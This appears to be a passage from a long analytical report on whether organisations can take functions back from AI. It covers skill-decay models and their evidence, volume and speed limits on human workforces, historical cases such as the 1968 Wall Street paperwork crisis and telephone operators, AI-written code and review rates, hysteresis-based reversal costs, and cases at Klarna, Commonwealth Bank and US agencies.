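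"Centuries" could still be right if people learn very slowly. The paper contains a much lower learning rate, 0.013, which the researchers estimated from school test scores. The equations give these times for the two sets of rates:

| | Simulation rates | School-score rates |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate α, decay rate β | 0.05, 0.03 | 0.013, 0.004 |
| Starting capability | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Capability after 10 units of complete delegation | 0.59 | 0.61 |
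| Time to regain the starting level | 20 units | 8 units |
| Time for complete delegation to reduce H to 0.01 | 146 units | 1,040 units |
| Time to recover from H = 0 to H = 0.5 | 92 units | 352 units |

The paper doesn't state the time unit for the school-score rates. The most likely unit is a year, because the equation then gives a fall of about 1.5 points a year at 90% delegation, close to the average decline in the data. In that case, recovery from zero would indeed take about 350 years. But scores would get close to zero only after people had delegated everything for a thousand years, and people could recover from a decade of delegation in about eight years.

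Also, the fitted rate behind the 350 years measures how slowly a country's average score changes from one group of pupils to the next, not how fast a person learns. The 15-year-olds who took the tests were born knowing no mathematics and reached a capability of about 0.64 within roughly ten years of schooling.

The printed equations leave out retirement, which could bring a function's capability close to zero much sooner than forgetting does, since nearly all of today's practitioners will have stopped working in 45 years. Even then, rebuilding that capability would take as long as training newcomers, which is years for most occupations.

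### People who keep delegating

The recovery formula assumes that the AI system is gone. If it stays available, people near H = 0 keep delegating to it and never get the practice they need. A temporary ban may not help either. If K is 0.9 and people have recovered only to 0.8 when the ban ends, the system is still better than they are, so they start delegating again. To avoid this, they would have to get past 0.9, which takes about 135 time units from zero at the simulation's rates. Most of the lock-in therefore comes from the second equation, which describes delegation.

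The social-pressure term makes this lock-in implausibly strong. The dependent state remains stable even when K is zero, so people would keep handing all their work to a machine that can do none of it, only because everyone else does.

A population can get stuck with AI even when people relearn quickly. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models skill that grows fastest when people have the least of it. People in the model tend to copy peers whose work is worth more. If an expert's unaided work is worth 1, a population of experts adopts AI only when AI-assisted work is worth more than 1. With the model's usual rates, the population returns to unaided work only when the value of AI-assisted work falls below about 0.32. A person who gives up AI starts with almost no skill and must keep working without it long enough for others to find the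 results worth copying. Doubling the speed of relearning raises the threshold for returning to 0.49, but changing how fast skills erode doesn't affect it.

*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap. In its model, the population jumps to high AI use when the benefit of AI rises to 0.925 and jumps back only when the benefit falls to 0.325. The model also includes an opposing effect, in which AI-assisted work loses value as more people produce similar things. If this effect is strong enough, the two separate stable states disappear.

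In both models, people compare what they and their peers earn now, and nobody plans ahead. An insurer can plan ahead, paying handlers to work slowly and badly for six months because it expects them to improve. The models therefore describe a profession of freelancers better than an organisation that has decided to take a function back.

Lambiotte also finds that two populations with the same AI use and the same average skill can end in opposite states, depending on how skill is divided between those who use AI and those who don't. A single average like H can hide this division. The insurer should therefore measure skill separately for handlers who still decide claims unaided and for those who rely on the system.

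A tipping point can have other causes. In a model by Acemoglu and co-authors (2026), sufficiently accurate AI advice gives people less reason to make the effort that also adds to common knowledge. Several models with different mechanisms now produce tipping points, so the idea is worth testing. But this is weak evidence that real tipping points exist, because modellers can produce them from many plausible assumptions.

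### What the data can support

Park and colleagues estimated decay rates from studies of pupils, endoscopists, users of satellite navigation and airline pilots. Each study supplied one loss over one period, and a single loss always yields some decay rate, so the estimates could not have shown the equation to be wrong. Some of the losses are also doubtful. The researchers treat the fall in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study as pure loss of skill, although the doctors' workload changed at the same time. They also treat a 38% failure rate among pilots as a 38% loss of capability. They compare the decay rates as one range, from 0.002 to 0.047, although some are per month, one is per week and one is per teaching session.

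Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. They fitted the first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using the share of people who use the internet as a proxy for D. They did not use the second equation, so even a perfect fit would not show whether K has a threshold. Using the internet is also very different from having a machine do one's mathematics.

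The researchers argue that their equation is better than simpler ones because it fits the scores with 3 parameters, while the others use 16 and 30. But their equation also needs a starting score for each country, apparently taken from the data, and the other equations' parameter counts include such starting values. Adding the 15 starting scores to the count for the researchers' equation would more than cancel its advantage on the measure they use.

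Many other factors could affect scores. The OECD mathematics average fell from 500 to 489 between 2003 and 2018, then to 472 by 2022, so most of the fall came in the period that included the pandemic. In *The State of Global Education, according to PISA*, the OECD's education director, Andreas Schleicher, writes that the data "do not give us the answer" to why performance is falling. He mentions digital distraction, absenteeism and changing attitudes to reading. *Student performance in PISA 2025*, also from the OECD, reports a further drop of nine points to 463. The fitted equation would give a drop of four or five points if its unit is a year. The larger drop isn't evidence of a cliff, because these other factors could have contributed.

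Direct comparisons of pupils who do and don't use AI have a similar weakness. The OECD (2026) reports that pupils who said they did not use AI to draft written assignments outperformed those who said they did, but weaker pupils may be more likely to use it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews evidence of this kind and concludes that it does not establish a decline in skill.

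Park and his co-authors estimate K by dividing an AI system's test score by an expert's and averaging the result over four tests, which cover general knowledge, short programming tasks, medical licensing and the American bar exam. This gives 0.86 for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, so AI would have crossed the threshold in 2023. Using a lower estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result alone reduces its average to 0.83, which is below the threshold. Passing exams also doesn't show that a system can run a claims department.

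The researchers write that current evidence supports their decay rates but not the two stable states or the threshold, which they call "a model-derived hypothesis rather than an established empirical fact". They also suggest that statistical warning signs could reveal an approaching threshold, but this would work only if the threshold exists.

### An experiment on recovery

Park and his co-authors cite a result from the school mathematics study by Bastani and colleagues as early support for their account of recovery. They write that pupils who kept up some practice with a restricted AI tutor "recovered fully". But those pupils had largely avoided the decline, so they had little to recover from.

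Other experiments were too short to show whether any losses last, a limitation Frigerio and colleagues point out in research of this kind. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 participants, who did worse and gave up more often once they no longer had AI. The logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, also measured only short-term changes in skill.

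A better test would follow people for months after they lose access to AI, because the models disagree about the shape of recovery. In Park et al.'s equation, people who have fallen to H = 0.1 regain skill slowly at first and about two and a half times as fast once they reach 0.5. In Lambiotte's model, they improve fastest at first and then slow down. Researchers could train several hundred people to a set standard, then randomly assign them to work unaided, delegate half the work or delegate all of it. They would then withdraw the AI, have everyone practise and test them weekly. Comparing them with a group of complete beginners would show how much their earlier skill helps.

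In a second stage, the researchers would give the AI system back to half the participants and let them choose how much to use it. If skill recovers without the system but fades again after it returns, continued delegation is the main cause of the lock-in. Separate groups could use systems with accuracies of, say, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%. A sharp drop in skill between two neighbouring accuracy levels would support a threshold, while a gradual decline across them would count against it.

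Results from newly trained volunteers, like the published half-lives, might exaggerate the danger for an established profession. To add some evidence about experienced people, the insurer could retest former handlers who stopped deciding claims at different dates, then time how long each takes to regain the standard.

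## When volume and speed outgrow any human workforce

Suppose such tests show that all 200 of the insurer's former handlers are as good as they ever were. The insurer may still be unable to hand claims back to them, because there may now be far more claims than 200 people can decide. A function can therefore become impossible to take back even when the people who used to do it have kept their skills.

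### The volume ratio

The number of people a function needs is

*people needed = yearly volume × minutes per case / working minutes per person per year*

The *volume ratio* is the number of people needed to handle today's volume by hand divided by the number who could be brought in to do it. If the ratio is above 1, there are too few people.

The insurer's 4,000 claims a week before the handover came to 208,000 a year. Suppose each claim took 90 minutes and each handler spent an average of 30 hours a week on claims, after allowing for holidays and meetings. Each handler then worked 93,600 minutes a year on claims, and the formula gives 208,000 × 90 / 93,600 = 200 handlers. If the insurer could reach 250 handlers by adding 50 agency staff, its volume ratio was 200 / 250 = 0.8.

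Five years later, a customer can file a claim in two minutes with a photograph. People now claim for scratches they would once have ignored, and the AI system decides 40,000 claims a week. Deciding them by hand would take 2,000 handlers, so the volume ratio is 8.

Volume is the easiest of the ratio's three inputs to measure, because the system logs every case. The minutes per case can come from old records or a timed trial. The trial should let people use ordinary software, since taking a function back from AI doesn't mean giving up computers. If better forms let a handler decide a claim in 45 minutes, the ratio falls from 8 to 4.

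The number of people who could be assembled is the least certain input, and it depends on the deadline. The insurer might have 250 people next month but 1,000 after a few training rounds, so a volume ratio means little without a stated deadline.

### When more people don't help

Hiring more handlers lets the insurer decide more claims at once, but it doesn't make any single claim faster. If a claim takes one person 90 minutes and customers must have an answer within an hour, 10,000 handlers would miss the deadline just as 200 would, unless several people can share the work on one claim. Speed therefore needs a separate test, because no number of staff is enough if the fastest possible human response is slower than the function allows.

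People need roughly a quarter of a second to press a button after seeing a light. Automated trading firms respond to a change in price within millionths of a second, so no human trader can take over that work at its present speed.

But many speed requirements are conventions. The insurer's customers expect their money within the hour, but most could wait a week. A stock exchange could collect orders and match them once a day, which would give human traders time to think. The exchange would have to impose this on everybody, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose money to faster rivals.

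Other speed limits are physical. A car has a few hundredths of a second to trigger an airbag, and no rule can extend that. But people never performed that function, so there is no handover to reverse. The speed test matters most for functions that people used to perform slowly and that sped up after the handover.

### The Wall Street paperwork crisis

In the late 1960s, American stockbrokers had more paperwork than their clerks could handle, even though the clerks had never stopped doing it. Each trade required order slips, confirmations and ledger entries, and messengers carried paper share certificates from one firm to another. Average daily volume on the New York Stock Exchange rose from about 5 million shares in 1964 to about 13 million in 1968. Brokers hired more clerks, but the new clerks made mistakes that others had to find and correct. By December 1968, the value of shares that brokers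 had sold but failed to deliver on time exceeded $4 billion.

The exchange responded by slowing trading down. For several weeks from January 1968 it closed at 2 p.m. instead of 3.30 p.m., and from June until the end of the year it closed every Wednesday so that clerks could catch up. Shorter hours continued in 1969. More than a hundred brokerage firms failed or merged during these years, although falling share prices in 1969 and 1970 were also to blame. The lasting remedy was to keep the certificates in a central depository and record their owners by computer, so that the paper no longer had to move.

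Americans now trade more than 10 billion shares a day across exchanges and private trading venues. Suppose, generously, that 100,000 clerks using the methods of 1968 could have kept up with 10 million shares a day. Today's volume would then need 100 million clerks, well over half the American workforce. That number depends on the assumption about clerks, but even a tenth of it, 10 million people, is more than any country would take away from other work.

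This calculation removes all computers, not only the AI. If regulators banned AI from choosing trades, ordinary software could still record and settle them. The figure of 100 million clerks therefore measures society's dependence on computers and is a poor guide to what reversing AI trading would require.

### Telephone operators

Telephone companies expected a similar shortage and automated before it happened. Operators once connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) uses company archives to trace how AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, replaced its operators with machines between 1919 and 1978.

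One reason was that the work per call could grow with the network. A network of *n* subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. In large cities, one operator usually took the caller's request and passed it to a second, and sometimes a third helped to reach the right exchange. The minutes per case in the formula are therefore not always constant, so a ratio based on a small trial can be too low. But the national figures don't show this effect clearly, since the industry employed 12.7 people per million calls in both 1907 and 1922.

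In 1930, an AT&T memorandum warned that if growth continued, the company would "in a few years" need most of the young women in American cities as operators. But the country made about 5% fewer calls in 1932, during the Great Depression, than in 1927. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) describes AT&T's operators as almost exclusively young, white, American-born women. AT&T made the shortage worse by choosing to hire from such a narrow group, although Feigenbaum and Gross think it would have faced the same difficulty with a wider pool.

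High turnover also made operator jobs harder to keep filled. In 1920, operators were only about 4% of the nearly three million working women in that group. But up to 40% of operators left each year, so a company with 100 posts could need 40 recruits annually. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that nearly 14% of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point. An organisation planning a reversal would need to know how many people it can recruit each year, as well as how many it can recruit at the start.

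Connecting the mobile calls Americans made in 2024 by hand would take about 4.7 million operators, assuming an average call of three minutes and the workload operators had in 1920. Feigenbaum and Gross give figures that imply about 140,000 operators in 1920, when Americans made roughly 23.5 billion calls, or about 170,000 per operator. RCR Wireless' *Cellular by the numbers* (2025) reports that Americans talked on mobile phones for more than 2.4 trillion minutes in 2024, which is 800 billion calls at three minutes each.

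That would be an enormous workforce, but only about 3% of American workers. If volume were the only obstacle, people might therefore be able to connect today's calls by hand, contrary to common belief. The number of workers needed would be higher than this estimate, because finding one line among hundreds of millions takes longer than finding one among a few thousand. Speed is a firmer obstacle. When a caller is travelling, the network has to move the call from one mast to the next within a fraction of a second, which no operator could do.

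### How much code AI systems write

Software is the clearest current example of a function whose volume is growing quickly under AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, its AI system, wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its products and internal systems in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

Whether people could take the work back depends more on the growth in Anthropic's code output than on this share. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer added eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, so writing the same number of lines at the old pace would take eight times as many engineers. If output had stayed the same, the engineers who used to write the code could in principle write it again, regardless of this share.

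Lines of code are a poor measure of work, though, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with the newest model as without AI. The company believes the true gain was somewhat smaller, which would make the volume ratio for the same engineers 8 in lines of code but less than 4 in useful work.

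Anthropic is also an extreme case, and it sells the system whose output it reports. Fortune (2026) cites a study in *Science* that found AI wrote about 29% of the functions in a sample of American Python code on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. AI use has spread since then. In another report, Anthropic says the share of GitHub projects with activity by AI coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025.

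Independent researchers have followed one company more closely. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a software firm whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. They counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting. The results were:

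| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

If the developers returned to their old pace, the firm would need about 2.1 times as many of them to produce the same number of changes. The real ratio is probably higher, because the median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. But a firm could eventually hire two or three times as many developers, provided its competitors weren't trying to hire the same people.

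AI accounts for only part of the doubling. He and his colleagues compared output before and after developers adopted AI tools, and their main estimate is a gain of about 46%. They describe the firm as an unusually favourable case, with unlimited spending on AI tools and many new projects, so gains at other companies should be smaller.

### Could people at least check the code?

If people can't write all the code, they might still review it. People who understand the code are better placed to take it over later, though reviewing it doesn't itself return the work to them. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck once AI systems write code faster than people can read it.

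At the firm in the study, the number of changes had already grown 3.1 times while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times. To get back to reviewing 89% of changes, people would have to do about 31% more reviews than they do now. To restore the old share of reviews with written comments, they would have to do 86% more reviews with comments. The firm could do this if it gave reviewing priority over writing new code, but it handed most of the extra reviewing to AI instead.

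He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later undid, so they see no sign of a sudden drop in quality. That is reassuring about the product but is little evidence of whether people still understand it. Errors can also take longer to appear than the study lasted.

Later figures from other organisations are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no trace of AI, the same share as in early 2024, before AI agents were in use. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about eight percentage points lower, but that gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor. Among the contributors with the most automated output, people reviewed fewer than 30% of changes. This group's rate was only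 about 50% in early 2024, so AI can't fully explain why it is lower than the rate for other contributors.

### The rewriting of Bun

The largest single example shows how much the volume ratio depends on the deadline. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025.

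About 64 copies of Claude worked at once at the peak. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that they finished a first draft in about two days, but none of it compiled, so it could not yet run. Claude then corrected the errors until Bun passed its existing tests, which make more than a million checks. Other copies of Claude reviewed the code, while Sumner watched the process and changed the instructions when something went wrong. The translation introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found evidence that it contained an unreleased version of Bun, which supports Sumner's claim that the new code is in use.

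Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year to do the work by hand. Finishing in 11 days, as the AI system did, would have taken about 100 such engineers, and they would probably have gotten in one another's way.

Reviewing the translated code would also be slow. The translation added just over a million lines. If a person can check 300 lines an hour, the formula gives a little over two years of work for one reviewer, or 11 days for about 70 reviewers. The 300-line rate is only a guess, but the true rate would have to be far higher for one person to check the code in the time Claude took to write it.

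The team has to keep Bun working, but it doesn't have to be able to repeat the rewrite at that speed, since that was a single project. Sumner chose a translation that closely follows the original, partly so that his colleagues could still maintain it. This makes it easier to return to human maintenance than the size of the project suggests, at least while the people who know the original are still there.

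### Does all the volume matter?

The best objection to the volume ratio is that much of the volume exists only because automation made the work practical. Sumner writes of rewriting Bun by hand, "We never would've done that." Anthropic describes a similar case, in which Claude made more than 800 corrections that one engineer thought would have taken a person four years. Without AI, that work would probably have stayed undone. If people took software development back, they could leave such work undone, so counting the engineers needed to do all of it exaggerates how hard taking it back would be.

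For the insurer, the choice of baseline decides the verdict. Assume again that it can muster 250 people:

| Baseline | Claims a week | Handlers needed | Volume ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of today's claims | 40,000 | 2,000 | 8 |
| All claims before the handover | 4,000 | 200 | 0.8 |
| Urgent claims before the handover | 800 | 40 | 0.16 |
| Urgent claims today | 6,000 | 300 | 1.2 |

The last row accounts for how people adapt. Garages used to return a repaired car and wait for the insurer to pay. Once payments began to arrive within the hour, garages stopped giving credit, so a driver with a dented door now can't collect the car until the insurer decides the claim. Many more claims have become urgent, and the minimum service has grown from 800 claims a week to 6,000. Returning to the service of five years ago would leave thousands of people without a car.

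The same choice changes the telephone calculation. If today's 340 million Americans each made 266 calls a year, as they did in 1927, about 530,000 operators could connect them all, though people who no longer write letters or live near their relatives may need more calls than that. Connecting only emergency calls, about 240 million a year, would take around 1,400 operators, or several times that to cover busy periods and remote places. That workforce looks manageable, unlike the 4.7 million operators that put the function out of reach.

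The fairest baseline is therefore today's minimum service. It excludes claims for scratches, which customers could do without, but includes needs that have arisen since the handover. It is harder to measure than total volume because nobody can read it from a log. The insurer would have to examine a sample of claims and assess what would happen to each customer if they had to wait.

### Volumes that cannot shrink

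Whether a function can shrink depends largely on who or what sets its volume. Brokers could trade less in 1968 because most investors could postpone a purchase until Thursday. The insurer can discourage small claims by charging a fee. A hospital can't reduce the number of people who have heart attacks, and an ambulance service can't ask callers to wait until its backlog clears. For tasks like these, the size of the population and its rate of illness set the minimum volume that people would have to handle if they took the work back from AI systems.

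Sometimes an opponent determines the volume of work. Anthropic reports that one of its models found more than ten thousand serious weaknesses in important software within the first weeks of a security project. Repairing weaknesses quickly enough is now harder than finding them. A company that gave up AI could choose to write fewer new features, but it would still face as many attacks. If attackers use AI to find weaknesses, how much work defenders have and how quickly they must do it depend on what the attackers' machines can do. The same is true for a bank that has to stop automated fraud.

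High volume can also leave behind output that people must maintain after the pace slows. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, the code grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. Even if the developers returned to their old pace, they would still have about 60% more code to maintain. If maintenance grows in proportion to the amount of code, the firm would need about 60% more people to do it. Deleting features would reduce this work, but only if customers had not come to rely on them.

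## What reversal costs, and why a function can stay with AI after the reasons for it have gone

An organisation may have enough skilled people to take a function back and still leave it with AI because the change would cost too much. *Reversal cost* includes both the one-time cost of the change and the ongoing costs that follow.

### What the bill contains

Suppose the insurer wants people to decide today's 6,000 urgent claims a week, which takes 300 handlers, and it has to recruit all of them. Its bill might look like this:

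| Item | Cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and training 300 handlers | £6 million | Quotations and payroll |
| Offices, computers and claims software | £2 million | Quotations |
| Leaving the AI contract early | £1 million | The contract |
| Redesigning processes built around AI | £3 million | Estimate |
| Slower and worse decisions during the change | £4 million | Estimate |
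| One-off total | £16 million | |
| Extra running cost | £10 million a year | Payroll, minus AI fees |

The first three items will appear in the insurer's accounts once it pays for them. The next two are harder to measure, even afterwards. Managers and programmers would spend months changing forms, appeals procedures and links with garages, and payroll records rarely separate that time from their other work. The insurer would also have to guess how many customers would leave after waiting three weeks for a decision. Some costs never appear in its accounts, such as the bus fares of a customer whose car is stuck at the garage.

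The extra running cost matters most in this example. Handlers at £40,000 each cost £12 million a year, and the insurer saves £2 million in AI fees, so its running costs rise by £10 million a year. If its *cost of capital*, the yearly return it has to pay or give up on the money it uses, is 10%, paying that increase indefinitely is equivalent to paying £100 million today, about six times the total one-off cost.

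Real figures for the difference in running cost are rare. PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* (2026) reports that a chatbot at Ingka Group, which runs most IKEA stores, handled about 3.2 million conversations and saved nearly €13 million. That is about €4 per conversation, which Ingka would presumably have to pay again if people took the conversations back.

Ingka retrained about 8,500 call-centre workers as interior design consultants, so it would not have to search for people who once did the work if it took the function back from AI. But those consultants now help to run a sales channel that brought in €1.3 billion by the end of the 2022 financial year, and moving them back to the phones would put some of those sales at risk. The reversal cost includes this lost income, even though it doesn't appear on an invoice.

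### Two thresholds instead of one

In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit published a model of when firms enter and leave a market if both moves cost money and prices are uncertain. It also fits an organisation that chooses between people and AI. The costs of switching are *sunk*, meaning the organisation can't get the money back if it changes its mind. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) gives hiring workers as an example of a sunk cost of entry, and severance pay as a cost of exit.

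Start with the case without uncertainty. A government agency would pay $100 million to hand its benefit decisions to AI and $400 million to take them back. Its cost of capital is 10%, so spending $100 million is equivalent to paying $10 million a year indefinitely, and spending $400 million is equivalent to paying $40 million a year. If *r* is the cost of capital, K the one-off cost of handing over and L the one-off cost of taking back, the agency should

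*hand over when AI saves more than rK a year, and take back when AI costs more than rL a year extra*

The agency therefore hands the function to AI when doing so saves more than $10 million a year, but takes it back only when that would save more than $40 million a year. Between these thresholds, it leaves the function where it is.

Suppose an agency hands a function to AI because doing so would save $12 million a year. Later the supplier raises its prices until the AI system costs $30 million a year more than people would. Reversing the handover would cost the equivalent of $40 million a year, so on these figures the agency would be right to keep the system, even though it would not choose it if it were starting again.

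### Why uncertainty widens the gap

Suppose the AI system costs an extra $50 million a year, which is above the $40 million threshold. A court ruling next year will permanently fix the extra cost at either $80 million or $20 million a year, with equal probability.

If the agency takes the function back immediately, it avoids an average of $50 million a year, which is worth $500 million today. After paying the $400 million, it is $100 million better off than if it kept AI forever. If it waits a year, it bears the $50 million for that year, but it can see the ruling first and reverse only if the ruling goes badly. Reversing would then avoid $80 million a year, worth $800 million, for a net gain of $400 million. A 50% chance of gaining $400 million in a year's time is worth about $182 million today, so waiting is better.

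With a possible swing of $30 million in either direction, immediate reversal is the better choice only when AI's extra cost exceeds $65 million a year. Uncertainty also discourages handovers. By the same reasoning, the agency should hand the function over immediately only if AI saves more than $35 million a year, instead of $10 million. The gap between the two thresholds doubles from $50 million to $100 million.

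In Dixit's model, prices change continually. A close relative of his model suits the agency, whose saving can turn into a loss. In this version, the yearly saving rises and falls at random with no trend, and the standard deviation of its change over a year is σ. The thresholds lie a distance *h* above and below r(K − L)/2, where

*h − tanh(bh)/b = r(K + L)/2, with b = √(2r)/σ*

For the agency, this gives:

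| Typical change in a year (σ) | Hand over when AI saves more than | Take back when AI costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | $40 million extra |
| $5 million | $21 million | $51 million extra |
| $10 million | $32 million | $62 million extra |
| $20 million | $50 million | $80 million extra |

Real firms do seem to wait. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, observes that firms stay in business for long periods despite operating losses, and that prices can fall well below average variable cost without driving them out.

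More uncertainty does not always mean more delay, though. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* confirms that the gap tends to widen as sunk costs rise, but finds that the effect of volatility depends on the process generating the uncertainty. When shocks last longer, well-entrenched firms become more likely to leave, which makes sense because they have less reason to expect conditions to improve. Weeds (1999), in *‘Reverse Hysteresis’*, describes research projects that firms may abandon early, sometimes while they still expect a profit. An organisation still testing an AI system may likewise drop it quickly. The wide gap is more relevant after the handover, when dropping the AI means rebuilding something else.

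### How the gap grows as staff and premises disappear

The $400 million is unlikely to be the cost on the day of the handover. At first the agency's staff still work in the building and their software still runs, so taking the function back might cost $50 million. Two years later many of them have left and the agency has given up its offices. After five years it also has to replace the software and train a new workforce. With typical yearly changes of $10 million, the thresholds might move like this:

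| Time since the handover | Cost to take back | Threshold without uncertainty | Threshold with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few weeks | $50 million | $5 million extra | $23 million extra |
| Two years | $200 million | $20 million extra | $41 million extra |
| Five years | $400 million | $40 million extra | $62 million extra |

An AI system's extra cost of $45 million a year would justify a reversal in the second year but not in the fifth, even if nothing about the system changes in between.

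The table holds each cost fixed, but an agency that expects reversal to become more expensive has less reason to wait. Suppose again that a court ruling next year will raise or lower AI's extra annual cost by $30 million, and that taking the function back now costs $200 million. If reversal will still cost $200 million next year, the agency should act now only if AI's extra cost exceeds $45 million a year. If reversal will cost $400 million next year, that threshold falls to about $28 million. Uncertainty is therefore a poor reason to delay when the people needed for the reversal are leaving, because their departure raises its cost.

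### What companies reversed in customer service

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, often appears in lists of companies that returned work from AI to people. In early 2024 it launched a customer service chatbot that it said could do the work of about 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that the AI approach had led to "lower quality" and that Klarna was recruiting people again (Fortune, 2025).

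Klarna's new recruitment began with a pilot of two agents, who worked remotely and logged in when needed, according to Mezha's *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*, which cites Bloomberg. Briefly's *As lucrative tech jobs vanish, one company is turning to gig work* reports that a Klarna spokesperson called it a small test meant to complement the AI setup, "not replace it or signal a reversal". The pilot was at most a very small partial reversal, about a year after the chatbot's launch, because people did not resume the whole function.

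Klarna doesn't seem to have had trouble finding workers. It planned to recruit students, people in rural areas and keen users of its app, so it did not depend on rehiring its former agents. A company can do this when newcomers learn the job quickly, but a hospital could not replace its radiologists this way.

These reports do not include the cost of the recruitment, but Klarna expected the chatbot to add about $40 million to its annual profit, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. If that forecast was right and left out the damage from poor service, a full reversal could pay for itself only if that damage exceeded about $40 million a year, even if recruitment and training were free.

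Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reports that Klarna's workforce fell from around 7,000 in 2022 to about 3,000, and that Siemiatkowski expects it to fall below 2,000 by 2030. About 20% of employees leave each year, and Klarna does not replace them. At that rate, half of any group of experienced staff would be gone in about three years.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed its AI-driven job cuts faster and more completely, but it did so before the staff had left. In July 2025 the bank announced 90 job cuts, 45 of them because of a new AI "voice bot" that answered customers' calls, as American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*.

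Employees disputed this. The Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong* says calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank withdrew the 45 job cuts, apologised and told Information Age that the jobs had not been redundant. The affected employees could stay in their jobs, move within the bank or leave with a payment.

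The bank did not state a cost, but it had no recruitment to pay for, and the voice bot could keep running. It cancelled part of the handover about a month after announcing it, when changing course is cheapest, so we can learn little from this case about what a later reversal would cost.

The handover continued, and by May 2026 the bank's chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten customer conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that an outsourcing company in Johannesburg had cut hundreds of jobs supporting the bank's online chat. The bank did not employ these people, so it can't bring them back by withdrawing a redundancy notice.

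Earlier in 2026, The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push* reported that the bank had set up a A$90 million programme to build its employees' AI skills. The programme may help them find other work at the bank, but it does not keep anyone practised at handling enquiries without AI.

Surveys suggest that companies that cut jobs because of AI often rehire. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* describes a survey of 2,000 American hiring managers by Robert Half, a staffing firm. Of these managers, 32% said their organisation had cut a role or let someone go mainly because of productivity gains from AI or automation, then hired for the same role again. Their reasons for rehiring included knowledge or context that AI could not replace (40%), a greater need for oversight or quality control (38%) and disappointing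 productivity gains (35%). Robert Half earns money when companies hire. A manager could also answer yes after a single rehire, so the survey does not show how often people took back a whole function.

The same article reports that, after its AI quality-control tools fell short, Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years. Some were former employees and others came from suppliers. Ford has not said that it dismissed all these engineers because of AI, and it still uses AI alongside them. The case shows that an organisation can sometimes find experienced people outside its former staff, as long as other companies still employ them.

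These examples probably make reversal look easier than it is in general. Customer service agents are fairly quick to train, and the companies changed course early. Organisations that found reversal too expensive would not appear among the examples. *AI Layoffs Backfire* mentions higher recruitment costs, extra training and disruption to customer service, but it gives no amounts, so the examples can't be used to estimate L.

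### When an AI model suddenly disappears

An organisation that suddenly loses its AI system has to give the work either to people or to another supplier, whatever it had planned. Two events in 2026 forced many organisations to make this choice at the same time.

In late February, President Trump ordered US government agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. The Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over how the military could use the company's AI. Most agencies had six months, but some moved within days. Republic World's *State Department Switches To OpenAI As US Agencies Start Phasing Out Anthropic* (2026) reports that the State Department was moving its internal chatbot, StateChat, to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by the following Monday. The Department of Health and Human Services told its staff to use other AI products such as ChatGPT and Gemini, and the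 Treasury also stopped using Anthropic's products.

The State Department and the health department therefore switched suppliers, and the State Department accepted a worse system to do so quickly. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* calls GPT-4.1 outdated, and TechRadar's *‘Anthropic’s Claude models are no longer available’* reports that the chatbot's new version had information only up to May 2024. An internal chatbot mostly assists employees who still do their own jobs, so the episode is weaker evidence about functions that agencies have handed over completely.

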